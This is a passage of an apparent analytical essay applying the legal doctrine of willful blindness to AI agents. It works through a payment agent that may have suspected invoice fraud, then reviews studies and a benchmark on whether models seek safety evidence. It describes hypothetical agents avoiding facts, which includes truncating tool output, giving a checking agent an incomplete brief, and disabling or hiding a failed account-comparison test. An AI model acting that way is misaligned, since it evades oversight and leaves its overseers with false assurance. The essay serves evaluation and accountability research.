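An agent that assigns the fact a probability of 0.9 meets this part of the test on any of these readings, while an agent at 0.5 meets it only if a court lets mere suspicion count. The vagueness of "highly probable" matters most around 0.7. Researchers who need a cutoff have to choose one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, gave models a scale on which "likely" meant 0.6 to 0.7 and "highly likely" meant 0.8 to 0.9. That scale has no legal authority, but anyone grading agents could use a similar one if they announce the cutoff before looking at the results.

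The exception in the *Model Penal Code* makes more sense at lower credences. Simons imagines Ben, who thinks there is a 70% chance that his package contains drugs, and says it "borders on incoherence" for Ben also to believe that it contains none. Jen puts the chance at 40%, so she can more easily believe that the package is clean while suspecting that it isn't. If "high" means more than 50%, the exception would hardly ever apply. Justice Kennedy did argue in his dissent that someone can see a high probability of infringement "but nonetheless conclude" that there is none.

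An AI agent may be more likely than a person to be in this position. It could estimate a 0.7 chance of fraud at one step and mark the invoice as genuine at the next. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone would have to decide whether the mark expressed a belief or just filled in a required field. Under *Global-Tech*, the mark would matter only as evidence that the agent believed fraud was less likely than its estimate indicated.

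### Evidence the agent received

An agent can receive evidence without forming the belief it supports, so a log of what the agent received does not establish what it believed. The presumption O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, that an agent knows whatever it received, would permit inferring the belief from the log even when the agent never formed it. For example, the agent may have opened a long email and made no use of the line about the supplier's bank. It may have mistaken the old account number for the new one. Or it may have read at step 4 that the supplier never changes banks and at step 200 that the account had changed, without connecting the two.

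Models sometimes fail to learn from evidence they have been shown. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and it could see its earlier results. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. After eight contracts, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%, and GPT-4.1's estimate had barely changed. A log of one of these runs would show repeated failures, so a reader could easily conclude that the model knew its chances were only even.

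A model can also reach different beliefs from the same evidence on different runs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Because the evidence was identical each time, an investigator could not have predicted a particular run's answer from the evidence alone.

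### Asking for a probability

The simplest way to measure an agent's credence is to ask for it. Smolin and Wilder tested how informative such answers are. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then used a model's answers to some prompts to infer a single credence for each case, and checked whether that credence predicted the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, the answer to one direct question about probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers combined. Weaker models' answers were much less informative.

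Researchers more often check whether stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that claims a model makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tests calibration with 300 prediction-market questions whose answers became known only after the models' training ended. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them, and every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most models' predictions still separated easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

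Poor calibration does not excuse an agent under the belief part of the test. An agent that is 90% sure of fraud in cases where only 60% prove fraudulent is overconfident, but it still has a credence of 0.9. It is more tempting to make the reverse error and infer a high credence from a high rate of fraud. If an agent reports a 0.3 probability of fraud for each invoice in a group and 80% prove fraudulent, it has underestimated fraud, but the 80% is not evidence that it secretly believed the higher figure. Calibration is useful to an investigator mainly when it is good, because the actual rate of fraud in similar cases is then a rough guide to what the agent would have thought.

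The probability an agent states may also have little connection to what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that training can lead a model to state distorted probabilities. One check is to repeat the question and reword it. They asked four model setups about 200 patients in each of four diagnostic tasks, five times per patient. They then asked again, telling the model how they would score its estimate. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the new wording changed the answers about as much as repeating the question did. For Llama 4 Scout, it changed them substantially more. Even stable answers are weak evidence of belief, since an agent trained to reassure people could give the same low figure every time.

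Agents often express suspicion in words rather than numbers. The invoice agent wrote that the change of account "looks suspicious", which has no obvious numerical value. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models turned such phrases into numbers much as people do, except that the numbers shifted with what the model already believed about the statement. Someone converting the agent's phrase into a credence would be wise to test how the same agent uses it about other invoices.

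### Offering bets

A bet makes the agent act on its credence instead of reporting it. Suppose a bet gains *w* points if the invoice is fraudulent and loses *l* points if it is genuine. An agent with credence *p* expects to gain *pw* and lose (1 − *p*)*l*, so it should accept if

*p* > *l* / (*w* + *l*).

An agent that risks 1 point to gain 2 shows only that its credence is above 0.33. To show a credence above 0.8, it has to risk 4 points to gain 1. An investigator can offer several bets to narrow down the odds at which the agent starts to refuse.

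The inference assumes that the agent acts only to maximize its expected score. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models' actions did not match their stated confidence. Its tests included whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's newer results are more encouraging. They gave models the same choice as a bet, as a probability cutoff and as a set of penalties for different mistakes. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet, but the strongest model acted almost the same way in all three versions. However, all the bets had break-even points between 5% and 33%, so they show when a model starts acting on a modest suspicion. Using bets to test whether a model thinks a fact highly probable requires the further assumption that they work equally well at high probabilities.

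Barkan and colleagues' contracts were also bets, which broke even at a 50% chance of success. The models' decisions roughly maximized expected utility, given their own estimates of success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually accepted about half the contracts, which was the ideal rate, but still predicted success too often, so its choices looked better calibrated than its stated estimates. The researchers attribute this gap to risk aversion, as the model required better than even odds before risking a loss. A risk-averse agent's bets understate its credence, so an agent that accepts a bet on fraud that risks a loss probably considers fraud at least as likely as the odds imply.

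### Precautions that need a suspicion to explain them

An agent may also reveal a suspicion without being asked. Suppose the payment agent pays $50 to keep this $10,000 transfer recallable for a week, and does not do so for any other supplier. This suggests that the agent suspects it may want the money back. If it bought the same protection for every payment, the purchase would not be evidence of a suspicion about this invoice.

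Such a precaution can show that the agent suspected something without showing that the suspicion was strong. Spending $50 to protect $10,000 makes sense at any credence above 0.005. Only a precaution costing about $7,000 would suggest a credence of 0.7. The payment itself also seems to be evidence against a strong suspicion, because an agent that cared about the company's money would be unlikely to send $10,000 to an account it thought was 80% likely to belong to a thief. The agent could have had that suspicion and paid anyway if it cared more about finishing the task, but an investigator would need separate evidence of that.

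A precaution comes with no stated probability, so its calibration is hard to measure directly. Experiments have instead studied models that may decline to answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence in four models was a much better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. The pattern also held in four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Stated confidence is therefore useful for predicting behavior, but it raises a difficulty for the belief prong, since an agent might report a low chance of fraud because it has already decided to pay.

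Yamin and colleagues let models diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then tested whether knowing a model's choice helped them predict the patient's true condition when they also knew the probability the model had stated in a separate session. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used, the choice should have added nothing. In one statistical test, the choice added information in all 16 combinations of model and task. In a second test, knowing the choice reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The models' actions therefore drew on information that their stated probabilities left out, though the difference was small in the stronger models.

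### One invoice and three figures

Suppose investigators can restart copies of the payment agent from the moment just before it paid. They ask twenty copies how likely it is that the new account belongs to a thief, and the answers average 0.3. They offer twenty other copies bets that it does. These copies will risk 3 points to gain 1, which makes sense only if the probability is above 0.75, but will not risk 5 points to gain 1, which would require a probability above 0.83, so they bet as if their credence were about 0.8. The investigators then open a fresh session with the agent, show it only the invoice and the supplier's records, and get an answer of 0.6.

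Whether the agent passes the belief prong depends on which figure is used. At 0.3, it fails on any reading of "high" that requires better than even odds. At 0.8, it passes if "high" means more likely than not, and probably also if it means considerably more than 50%. At 0.6, it passes only on the looser readings.

The test concerns the agent's credence at the time it paid, in that same run. The fresh session is the poorest guide to this credence because it lacks what the agent had read and reasoned through by then. Smolin and Wilder's finding about separate pieces of reasoning suggests that this missing context could easily make a large difference. The 0.6 is still a useful sign of what the model tends to think about invoices like this one.

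Choosing between 0.3 and 0.8 is harder, since both come from copies of the right run. The investigators could repeat both measurements on invoices where the signs of fraud are clearly weak or strong. If the agent says 0.3 whenever it bets as if the probability were 0.8, and 0.05 when it bets as if it were 0.2, then it ranks invoices consistently by how suspicious they are but states its probabilities on a compressed scale. In that case 0.8 is the better estimate. Smolin and Wilder found something similar in weaker models, whose answers often seemed to reflect a shared underlying credence without matching it numerically. If the agent also bets heavily on fraud when the invoice is clearly genuine, its bets are unreliable and the 0.8 should count for little. If the two measures vary independently, the agent may have no single credence for the test to use.

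Even if the agent gives a reliable figure, the investigation itself could have produced it. Asking how likely it is that an account belongs to a thief introduces the idea of theft, and the agent may work out an answer it had never considered. Offering the agent a bet could have the same effect. Researchers have found that asking people for a belief can affect what they do next, which is why Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions. Questioning a restarted copy avoids that effect because it cannot change what the original did. But the copy's answer shows what the agent would have concluded if asked, which may differ from what it believed when it paid.

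A similar difficulty arises when the law judges people. Simons describes a driver who put a loaded gun in his briefcase minutes before setting off and was not thinking about it when the police stopped him. He presumably still knew that he was carrying it. Another driver kept pace with the traffic without looking at her speedometer. She knew that almost everyone speeds but did not think of it at the time, and Simons leaves open whether she knowingly exceeded the limit. An agent that noted the suspicious change of account ten steps before paying is like the first driver. An agent that had all the relevant facts but did not infer fraud from them until an investigator asked is more like the second. Treating that agent as having believed in the fraud all along would turn many cases of carelessness into willful blindness.

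Investigators can reduce the problem by giving the copies a choice that does not mention fraud, such as which one of ten invoices to send to a human for review. If nearly every copy picks the invoice with the changed account, the agent was probably already treating that invoice differently from the others. This would show only that the agent found it the most suspicious of the ten, so investigators would still need the bets to estimate how likely the agent thought fraud was.

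## Second part: taking deliberate steps to avoid learning the fact

Even if the invoice agent was nearly certain of fraud, it was willfully blind only if not opening the file counts as a deliberate action to avoid learning the truth. American judges disagree about how much a person must do to meet this requirement and what the person's reason must be.

### Whether failing to ask is an action

In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court required "active efforts" to avoid learning the fact, which suggests that merely failing to ask is not willful blindness. But the footnote supporting the Court's two requirements cites appeals decisions that required less. In *United States v. Florez* (2004), the Eighth Circuit called ignorance deliberate when a defendant had notice that crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". In *United States v. Draves* (1997), the Seventh Circuit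 accepted strong suspicion combined with "active indifference to the truth". An agent that suspected fraud and chose not to open the file would satisfy *Florez*, but that choice is hard to describe as an active effort.

An earlier Seventh Circuit opinion, *United States v. Giovannetti* (Posner, 1990), draws the line more clearly. Nicholas Janis rented out a house that a gambling ring used for taking bets by telephone. The house was a short way down a side street off his route to work, so he could easily have driven past to see what was going on, but he didn't. Judge Posner wrote that this was not active avoidance. It would have been active avoidance if the house had stood on his route and Janis, "fearful of what he would see", had gone another way. Janis lacked curiosity, but he "did nothing to prevent the truth from being communicated to him", and the same could be said of the invoice agent.

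Posner took the same view after *Global-Tech*. Roberto Macias moved money from the United States to Mexico for a drug cartel. He said he thought the money came from smuggling people, but he never asked. In *United States v. Roberto Macias*, Posner (2015) reversed Macias's conviction, which carried a 25-year sentence, because there was no evidence that he had acted to avoid confirming his suspicions, if he had any. If a cartel member had offered to tell him what the cartel smuggled and Macias had replied "I don't want to know", that would have been enough. But Posner allowed that a failure to ask is sometimes "a ducking of responsibility, a violation of duty", and is perhaps then equivalent to evasive action. Macias had no duty to ask, since he could move the money without knowing where it came from.

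The Seventh Circuit has since relied considerably on that exception. In August 2026 it upheld the fraud convictions of Carrie Musselman, a chiropractor who overbilled Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. According to the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026), her practice stuck a pain-relief device to patients' ears and billed it under a code for surgical implants. It received an average of $6,500 for each device, which cost $500 or less. Six employees told her the code looked wrong. Musselman argued that no evidence showed she had taken steps to avoid the truth. The judges replied that, even if the evidence of outward acts was thin, she had failed to ask natural and obvious questions. They said she had a "heightened" obligation to ask them because she owned the business. They took that idea from Manion (2022), in *United States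 v. William Mikaitis*, a case about a doctor on drug charges.

This is hard to reconcile with what the jury was told. The trial judge had instructed the jurors not to find knowledge merely because Musselman "failed to make an effort to discover the truth". Posner had complained in *Macias* that a similar clause was in tension with the rest of the instruction. The *Musselman* judges admitted that the line between avoidance and indifference is thin and deferred to the trial judge, who had called the decision to give the instruction a close call.

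An agent has no legal duties, but the role set by its instructions can serve a similar purpose. If the company told its payment agent to confirm any change of bank details, the agent's failure to open the file resembles Musselman's failure to ask. If the company told it only to send transfers that someone else had approved, the agent is closer to Macias. A role that includes checking rules out one innocent explanation for leaving the file shut, that checking was not the agent's job, but it doesn't show the actual reason.

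One appeals court did not have to decide whether leaving a report unread was enough to meet this part of the test. Gilbert Lopez and Mark Kuhrt were accountants for Robert Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme through his bank. Verrilli, Caldwell and Stamper recount in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that both men admitted receiving the bank's reports to regulators in Antigua but said they had not looked at them. The reports left out Stanford's enormous loans. The government argued that this testimony justified an instruction on deliberate ignorance, and the trial judge gave one. The appeals court held that any error in giving the instruction was harmless, because the government had substantial evidence that the accountants actually knew of the fraud.

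Appeals often end this way, as one did in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Fofanah*, which involved stolen vehicles. In a 2025 Fifth Circuit case about a physician's assistant who billed Medicare for unapproved injections, one judge thought it debatable whether the jury should have heard the instruction, but agreed that any error was harmless. Prosecutors who can prove deliberate ignorance can usually also offer evidence of knowledge, so courts have had fewer occasions than one might expect to say how little avoidance is enough.

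### Avoidance in the mind

In *Giovannetti*, Posner suggested that the effort to avoid knowledge could be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was a man named Josefik, who almost certainly believed that some scotch was stolen and resolutely refused to find out for sure. Twenty-five years later, in *Macias*, Posner acknowledged that he had used the phrase and wrote that it "sounds like judge playing psychologist".

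The phrase has mostly fallen out of use, but the Seventh Circuit still recognizes "psychological avoidance" alongside physical avoidance, and Musselman's convictions rested on it. The government nevertheless relied on outward evidence, proving which warnings she had received and which questions she did not ask, and left the jury to infer the avoidance from that evidence.

The *Musselman* judges also discussed *United States v. Tantchev* (2019), in which a man filled out customs forms for shipping containers that held stolen vehicles and testified that he never looked inside. The court thought a jury could infer that he had avoided looking on purpose, partly because he did not give the containers "the scrutiny he exercised in the other part of his business". This seems to be better evidence than a mere failure to ask a question, because laziness might explain why a man never inspects anything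 but probably not why he skips only the suspicious containers.

It is unclear what an effort of will would be in a language model, and an investigator who looked for one would repeat the mistake that Posner regretted. Two more ordinary behaviors come close to deliberate avoidance. The agent might write in its reasoning trace that it would be better not to look further into this supplier, which resembles "I don't want to know", although the agent says it to nobody. Or it might routinely consider checking the account on ordinary invoices but never on suspicious ones, which resembles the customs case.

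### Whether the motive must be to escape blame

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), Charles Jewell searched a car before driving it over the border. He looked in the glove compartment, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he saw a secret compartment that held marijuana but didn't try to open it. The Ninth Circuit thought a jury could conclude that he held back "to avoid responsibility in the event of discovery". For the next thirty years, its judges disagreed over whether prosecutors had to prove such a motive.

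A panel of fifteen judges decided in 2007 that prosecutors do not have to prove a defendant's motive for avoiding the truth. The defendant, Carmen Heredia, was driving her mother, another relative and two children to Tucson in a borrowed car when border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She admitted she had suspected drugs, because her mother was nervous and carrying a lot of cash. But she said she became suspicious only after the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to stop and look. Her lawyers argued that without a motive requirement the law would punish people who had good reasons not to investigate.

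Kozinski (2007) answered for the majority in *United States v. Heredia* that the word "deliberate" already protects such people. A choice made under coercion, in an emergency or without a meaningful alternative is not deliberate, so a driver who doesn't stop because stopping is dangerous has not deliberately avoided the truth. The majority considered any other reason for staying ignorant irrelevant, because it doesn't affect how much the person already knows.

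Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He would have required proof that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to deny knowledge if caught. He said FedEx knows that some of its packages contain drugs, but leaves them unopened to save time and money and to avoid offending customers. None of these reasons is an emergency, so he thought the majority's test would make FedEx a felon. Kozinski replied that a tiny percentage of bad packages does not make it highly probable that any particular package is bad, but that a carrier could properly be liable if it failed to investigate a package leaking white powder.

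That reply uses the belief prong to deal with the FedEx example, but it doesn't answer Kleinfeld's other example, in which a son thinks his mother has marijuana in her suitcase and puts the suitcase in the trunk without going through her clothes. The son may be nearly sure the marijuana is there, and no emergency stops him from looking, but he doesn't look because people don't search their mothers' luggage.

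The courts have not settled the dispute. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction with commentary, last updated in August 2026, still follows *Heredia*. The commentary adds that the government need not prove that the defendant avoided learning the fact in order to have a defense. Before *Global-Tech*, the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits had issued decisions requiring that motive. O'Toole observed in 2011 that the Supreme Court had left the question open. The Court treated Sham's motive for withholding information from his attorney as evidence that he had acted deliberately, not as a third requirement.

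Kleinfeld's rule would clear nearly every AI agent, because nobody can prosecute an agent, so it has little reason to prepare a defense. An agent is more likely to prefer not to know a fact because knowing it would mean stopping its task. Kozinski's rule covers that case, but it also covers an agent that ignores obvious signs of fraud just to save time. The Supreme Court's wording seems to fall between the two, because it requires the agent to act in order to stay ignorant but allows any reason for wanting to stay ignorant.

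### Five ways an agent can avoid a fact

Leaving a file unopened is only one way an agent can avoid learning a fact. The table lists five, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence of deliberate avoidance. The comparisons with human cases are inferences, since none of the courts in those cases was considering software.

| What the agent does | In the invoice case | Closest human case | Common innocent reason |
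|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a file unopened | It pays without opening the file with the confirmed account number. | Janis, who never drove past the house he rented out | The task did not seem to need the file. |
| Makes a query too narrow to find the problem | It searches the supplier's emails for the invoice number, but not for "bank" or "account". | Musselman, who asked the device's manufacturer about the billing code | Narrow searches are quick and return less clutter. |
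| Cuts off a tool's output | It asks for the first 20 lines of the payment history, where warnings come at the end. | Posner's imagined landlord, who changes his route to avoid seeing the house | A model can take in only a limited amount of text. |
| Gives a checker an incomplete brief | It asks a second agent to approve the invoice and does not mention the new account. | Pentalpha, which did not tell its attorney about the copying | Short summaries leave things out. |
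| Disables a test | It turns off the program that compares account numbers before each payment. | No close match in these cases | The test is slow or broken. |

The order depends mostly on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent that ignores the file would have stayed ignorant anyway. An agent that cuts off the payment history stops a warning it was about to receive, and an agent that disables the account comparison removes a safeguard someone else put there.

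A narrow query is harder to classify because the agent does make an inquiry, as Musselman did. After a nurse practitioner sent her an article warning that sellers' billing advice was mostly false, she wrote to the manufacturer asking whether she was committing fraud. The manufacturer referred her to one of its own consultants, who approved the code. The judges, as quoted by LAW.co, said defendants get no protection from steps "that are obviously not going to produce real answers". She could have called Medicare. The judges contrasted her with the defendant in *United States v. Ciesiolka* (2010), who had made several genuine attempts to confirm the age of someone he met online and had no better way left to try. An agent's narrow search counts against it only if a wider one was available and the agent had reason to think the narrow one would miss the problem. For example, it might have read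 a note at step 3 explaining that the company files notices about bank accounts under the supplier's name, and then searched by invoice number at step 9.

Agents often request only the start of a long document for efficiency. Cutting off output this way becomes suspicious if the agent knows that the warnings come last, or if it reads other suppliers' histories to the end. Efficiency is a weaker excuse for an incomplete brief, because mentioning the new account would take one sentence. An incomplete brief also gives the agent a favorable opinion to cite, like the one Pentalpha got from its attorney.

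Disabling a test is the most drastic of the five, but it isn't always avoidance. If the comparison has already run and failed, the agent knows the numbers don't match, and disabling the test only hides the failure from other people. Similarly, an internal auditor at Stanford's bank drafted a report stating that only 8% of the bank's assets could be verified. According to Verrilli and colleagues, Lopez was extremely angry, and the bank issued the report without that figure. Lopez had already read the figure, so removing it could not keep him ignorant. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the agent disabled the test before or after seeing the result.

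### Defining "deliberate" for an agent

None of these acts shows by itself that the agent wanted to stay ignorant, because an agent might do any of them on every invoice. Posner's imagined commuter was different because he changed his route based on what he expected to see. The customs case depended on a similar contrast between the containers and the rest of the man's business. These cases suggest a definition, although no court has adopted it. An agent deliberately avoids a fact if what it expects to learn causes it not to look, and it would have looked if it had expected harmless news. An investigator could check this with a counterfactual test, changing one feature of a situation, keeping the rest fixed and observing whether the agent's decision changes.

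A simple model shows what has to stay fixed. Let *p* be the agent's credence that the invoice is fraudulent. Opening the file costs the agent *C* in time and gives it *V* in other information useful for the task. If the file reveals fraud, the agent gains *G* from having caught it and loses *L* because it has to stop. The agent opens the file if

*V* + *pG* > *C* + *pL*.

When the agent expects harmless news, *p* is close to 0, and it opens the file if *V* is greater than *C*. It deliberately avoids the fact if it would open the file in that case but suspicion changes its decision, which happens when

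*p*(*L* − *G*) > *V* − *C* > 0.

Suppose *V* is 3, *C* is 1, *G* is 2 and *L* is 10. An agent with no suspicion compares 3 with 1 and opens the file. At a credence of 0.7, it compares 4.4 with 8 and leaves the file shut. An agent that cared more about catching fraud than about finishing would become more willing to look as its suspicion grew. Deliberate avoidance is distinctive because suspicion, which normally gives an agent a reason to check, stops it from checking.

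The comparison is uninformative when *V* is smaller than *C*. If the file contains only the account number, even an agent that suspects nothing has little reason to open it, so leaving it closed doesn't show that an agent is avoiding what it might find. An investigator can fix this by adding something the agent needs to the file, such as a purchase order number. If the agent then opens the file for ordinary invoices but tries to work without the purchase order number for suspicious ones, saving time is no longer a good explanation for the difference.

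### Four agents that did not look

If the company has told the agent not to open any files in the folder, the agent would have left this one shut whatever it expected to find. Under the definition, it therefore did not deliberately avoid the account number, although the person who wrote the instruction may have. But the agent may still have deliberately avoided the fact in other ways. In a fraud case that Wisconsin Law Journal (2012) reported, a defendant said she had simply followed orders. The court held that a reasonable jury could find deliberate avoidance because she failed to inquire further, given what she already knew. An agent with orders not to open files can usually still ask the company whether the supplier has changed banks. If it asks such questions when it expects reassurance but not when it expects bad news, its silence is deliberate.

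Another agent never thinks of the file. It has no expectation about the contents that could have caused it to hold back, so it doesn't meet the definition. But suspicion might be the reason the file never came up. If copies of the agent mentioned the file on nearly every ordinary invoice and never on a suspicious one, that would be the closest an agent comes to psychological avoidance. It could also be distraction, since a suspicious invoice gives the agent more to think about. An investigator could test this with an invoice that has an innocent complication, such as an unfamiliar currency. If the agent doesn't mention the file then either, distraction is the better explanation.

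An agent that skips every check on every invoice is also not avoiding anything deliberately. It resembles FedEx, and it may well be reckless or negligent. The definition is narrower than Kozinski's rule. A carrier that ignores leaking powder because it never inspects anything would be liable under *Heredia*, but its failure to look has nothing to do with what it expects to find. Kleinfeld's son also falls outside the definition, provided he would not have searched the suitcase anyway. But a blanket policy can itself be a way to avoid bad news. An agent might open attachments for the first thirty invoices, notice something odd in the thirty-first, and announce that it will skip attachments for the rest of the batch. Although it then treats every invoice the same way, the investigator should ask whether it would have adopted the policy if it had expected the remaining attachments to be harmless.

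The hardest case is an agent that learned in training not to look. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for finishing payments, and runs ended early with less reward when the model opened a file and found a problem. The model might learn to leave files shut when an invoice looks wrong, without thinking about whether to do so in any particular run. Its behavior would depend on how suspicious the invoice was, as a deliberate avoider's would.

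Training could produce that behavior in two ways. The model might have learned a reflex that makes it less likely to open attachments when it sees the words "new bank details", whatever it expects them to contain. Or it might have learned to predict that a file will stop the payment and to leave the file shut for that reason. An investigator could test which it was by keeping the invoice the same and adding a reliable note that the supplier's file confirms the new account. An agent with the reflex would still leave the file shut, but one that had avoided the file because it expected it to stop the payment would now open it, provided the file also contained something it needed.

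Under the definition, only the agent that anticipates bad news avoids the fact deliberately. Some lawyers would say that even this agent does not act deliberately if it acts from habit, because it hasn't thought its action through. The legal dictionary from which Kozinski took his meaning of "deliberate" lists "premeditated" and "fully considered" as well as "intentional". This objection may be decisive for a court, but it matters less to a company grading its payment agent, because an agent that stops checking whenever it expects to find fraud is dangerous whether or not it thinks it over each time.

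## Experiments on whether agents look for evidence

Economists have studied deliberate ignorance in people for about twenty years, and some of their methods also work for AI agents. In the best-known experiment, from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), people could decide whether to find out how their own choice would affect a stranger.

### People who could choose not to know

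Each participant chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. A coin toss had already determined how much each option paid the stranger. In one case, A paid the stranger $1 and B paid the stranger $5, so the participant could give up $1 to give the stranger $4 more. In the other case, the stranger's amounts were swapped, so A was better for both of them. Participants could click a button to find out for free which case they were in.

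*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), reports that 44% of participants who had to click to see the stranger's payment never did. When the coin had produced a conflict, only 37% of the participants who had to click chose B, the fair option, compared with 74% of a separate group who faced the same conflict but saw all the payments from the start. Everyone who faced a conflict without having clicked chose A, while 75% of those who had clicked chose B.

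Selfishness alone doesn't explain why 44% stayed ignorant. A purely selfish person takes the $6 whatever happens to the stranger and has no use for the information, but only 26% of participants took the $6 when they could see everything. If the two groups were alike, at least 18% of participants stayed ignorant but would have given up the dollar if they had known.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, pointed out more innocent reasons for not clicking. A click takes effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge harm from doing nothing less severely than harm from acting. So they gave each participant two folders, one marked as revealing the stranger's payments and the other as not revealing them, and told them to open one. Both choices then took the same effort and time, and both required an action. Even so, 53% opened the folder that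 kept them ignorant. In the conflict case, the share choosing B fell from 78% with full information to 22% with the two folders. Only 54 students took part, half of them as the strangers, so these percentages are rough.

Grossman and Hua combined 14 later studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, though the rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. The rate dropped sharply when the information appeared by default and people had to act to hide it. They warn that inattention, limited memory or short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. But participants who were ignorant by default readily chose to get the information when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse to be selfish, which would not be expected if they were merely inattentive.

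These experiments are relevant only to the avoidance prong. Because a coin decided whether A harmed the stranger, a participant who thought about it would have put the probability of harm at 0.5, which is too low to count as a "high probability" on most readings.

### A similar choice for AI models

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, which Omer Tafveez published in September 2026, introduces the SAFE benchmark. In one scenario, the model plays a clinical director deciding whether to launch an AI system for emergency triage. The model can first inspect a clinical validation report. The prompt gives the cost of inspecting, the probability that the report contains a problem, and how serious past problems have been. The model answers INSPECT or SKIP and explains its choice in three to five sentences. If it inspects, it reads about a problem and then decides whether to halt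 the launch, go ahead, or go ahead with a partial fix.

A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing. Tafveez combined five professional settings, three probabilities, four levels of severity, five cost conditions and three ways of presenting the evidence to make 900 environments, then ran four models five times in each. The table shows how often the models inspected when the prompt offered a named report.

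| Model | All conditions | From negligible to high severity | From 10% to 70% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

Severity affected how often the models inspected much more than probability did, though part of that effect may come from the kind of problem. A negligible problem was a mislabeled setting that affected nobody, whereas a high-severity problem was a bias against a protected group, which also created legal risk. As the number of points required for the report rose from 0 to 10, 30 and 60, every model except Opus inspected much less often.

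How the report was presented mattered less. In one version, the report might or might not exist in the project's records, and in another, the prompt mentioned only background materials. The decision about whether to inspect stayed the same in 74% to 97% of matched environments, depending on the model and the comparison. All four models inspected slightly more often when they had to search for a report than when the prompt offered them one.

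Models that inspected usually acted sensibly on what they found. When the problem called for a halt, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases. Opus inspected most often but halted least often overall. It halted in 53.0% of the runs where it inspected and chose a partial fix in another 29.2%. How often a model inspects is therefore a poor guide to how cautiously it acts afterward.

### What the report is worth

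Skipping a report was sometimes reasonable, because a report can cost more than it is worth. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by looking before choosing. Let *p* be the probability of a problem, *q* the probability that a problem would make the launch fail, and *c* the cost of inspecting.

A model that skips the report and launches can expect 100 − 250*pq* points, since a failure turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 150. A model that inspects and halts whenever it finds a problem can expect 100(1 − *p*) − *c*. Inspecting is therefore better by

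*p*(250*q* − 100) − *c*.

If every problem causes a failure, *q* is 1 and this becomes 150*p* − *c*. The table shows the result for each numerical cost in the benchmark.

| Cost of inspecting | 10% chance of a problem | 40% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +15 | +60 | +105 |
| 10 points | +5 | +50 | +95 |
| 30 points | −15 | +30 | +75 |
| 60 points | −45 | 0 | +45 |

When an inspection report uses up 60 points, inspecting is worthwhile only if the probability of a problem is above 40%. Saving points explains why a model would skip the report when the probability is 10%, but not when it is 70%, because skipping it then loses an expected 45 points compared with inspecting.

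It may have judged that many problems would not cause a failure. The prompt never gives *q*, and at a 70% chance of a problem and a cost of 60, skipping is the better choice if *q* is below about 0.74. The model may also have made a mistake. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% makes a free report seven times as valuable, yet the inspection rate rose by at most 21 percentage points. Opus seems to have inspected too often. It inspected in 85% of runs even when any problem would be negligible, and in most of those environments the report cost points and could not have improved its decision.

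Avoidance could also explain why a model skips a valuable report, but an avoidant model would look less as a problem became more likely, and GPT-5.5 and Sonnet looked more. o3 inspected slightly less at a 70% chance of a problem than at 40%. This is the only hint of avoidance here, and it is weak evidence because the difference is so small.

### The cost of looking and the consequences of finding

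Under one of the five cost conditions, asking for the report triggered a mandatory review that might cancel the project. This should have deterred a model avoiding bad news. Instead, GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet asked for the report nearly every time, and o3 also asked more often.

Tafveez then ran an experiment on 50 scenarios to separate the effect of losing points for looking at the evidence from the effect of having to act on it. In the baseline, the model could review the records without losing points and do what it liked with the findings. In one variation, it lost 60 points for reviewing the records but still had no duty to act on them. In another, it lost no points but had to address any concerns it found, which might delay or cancel the project.

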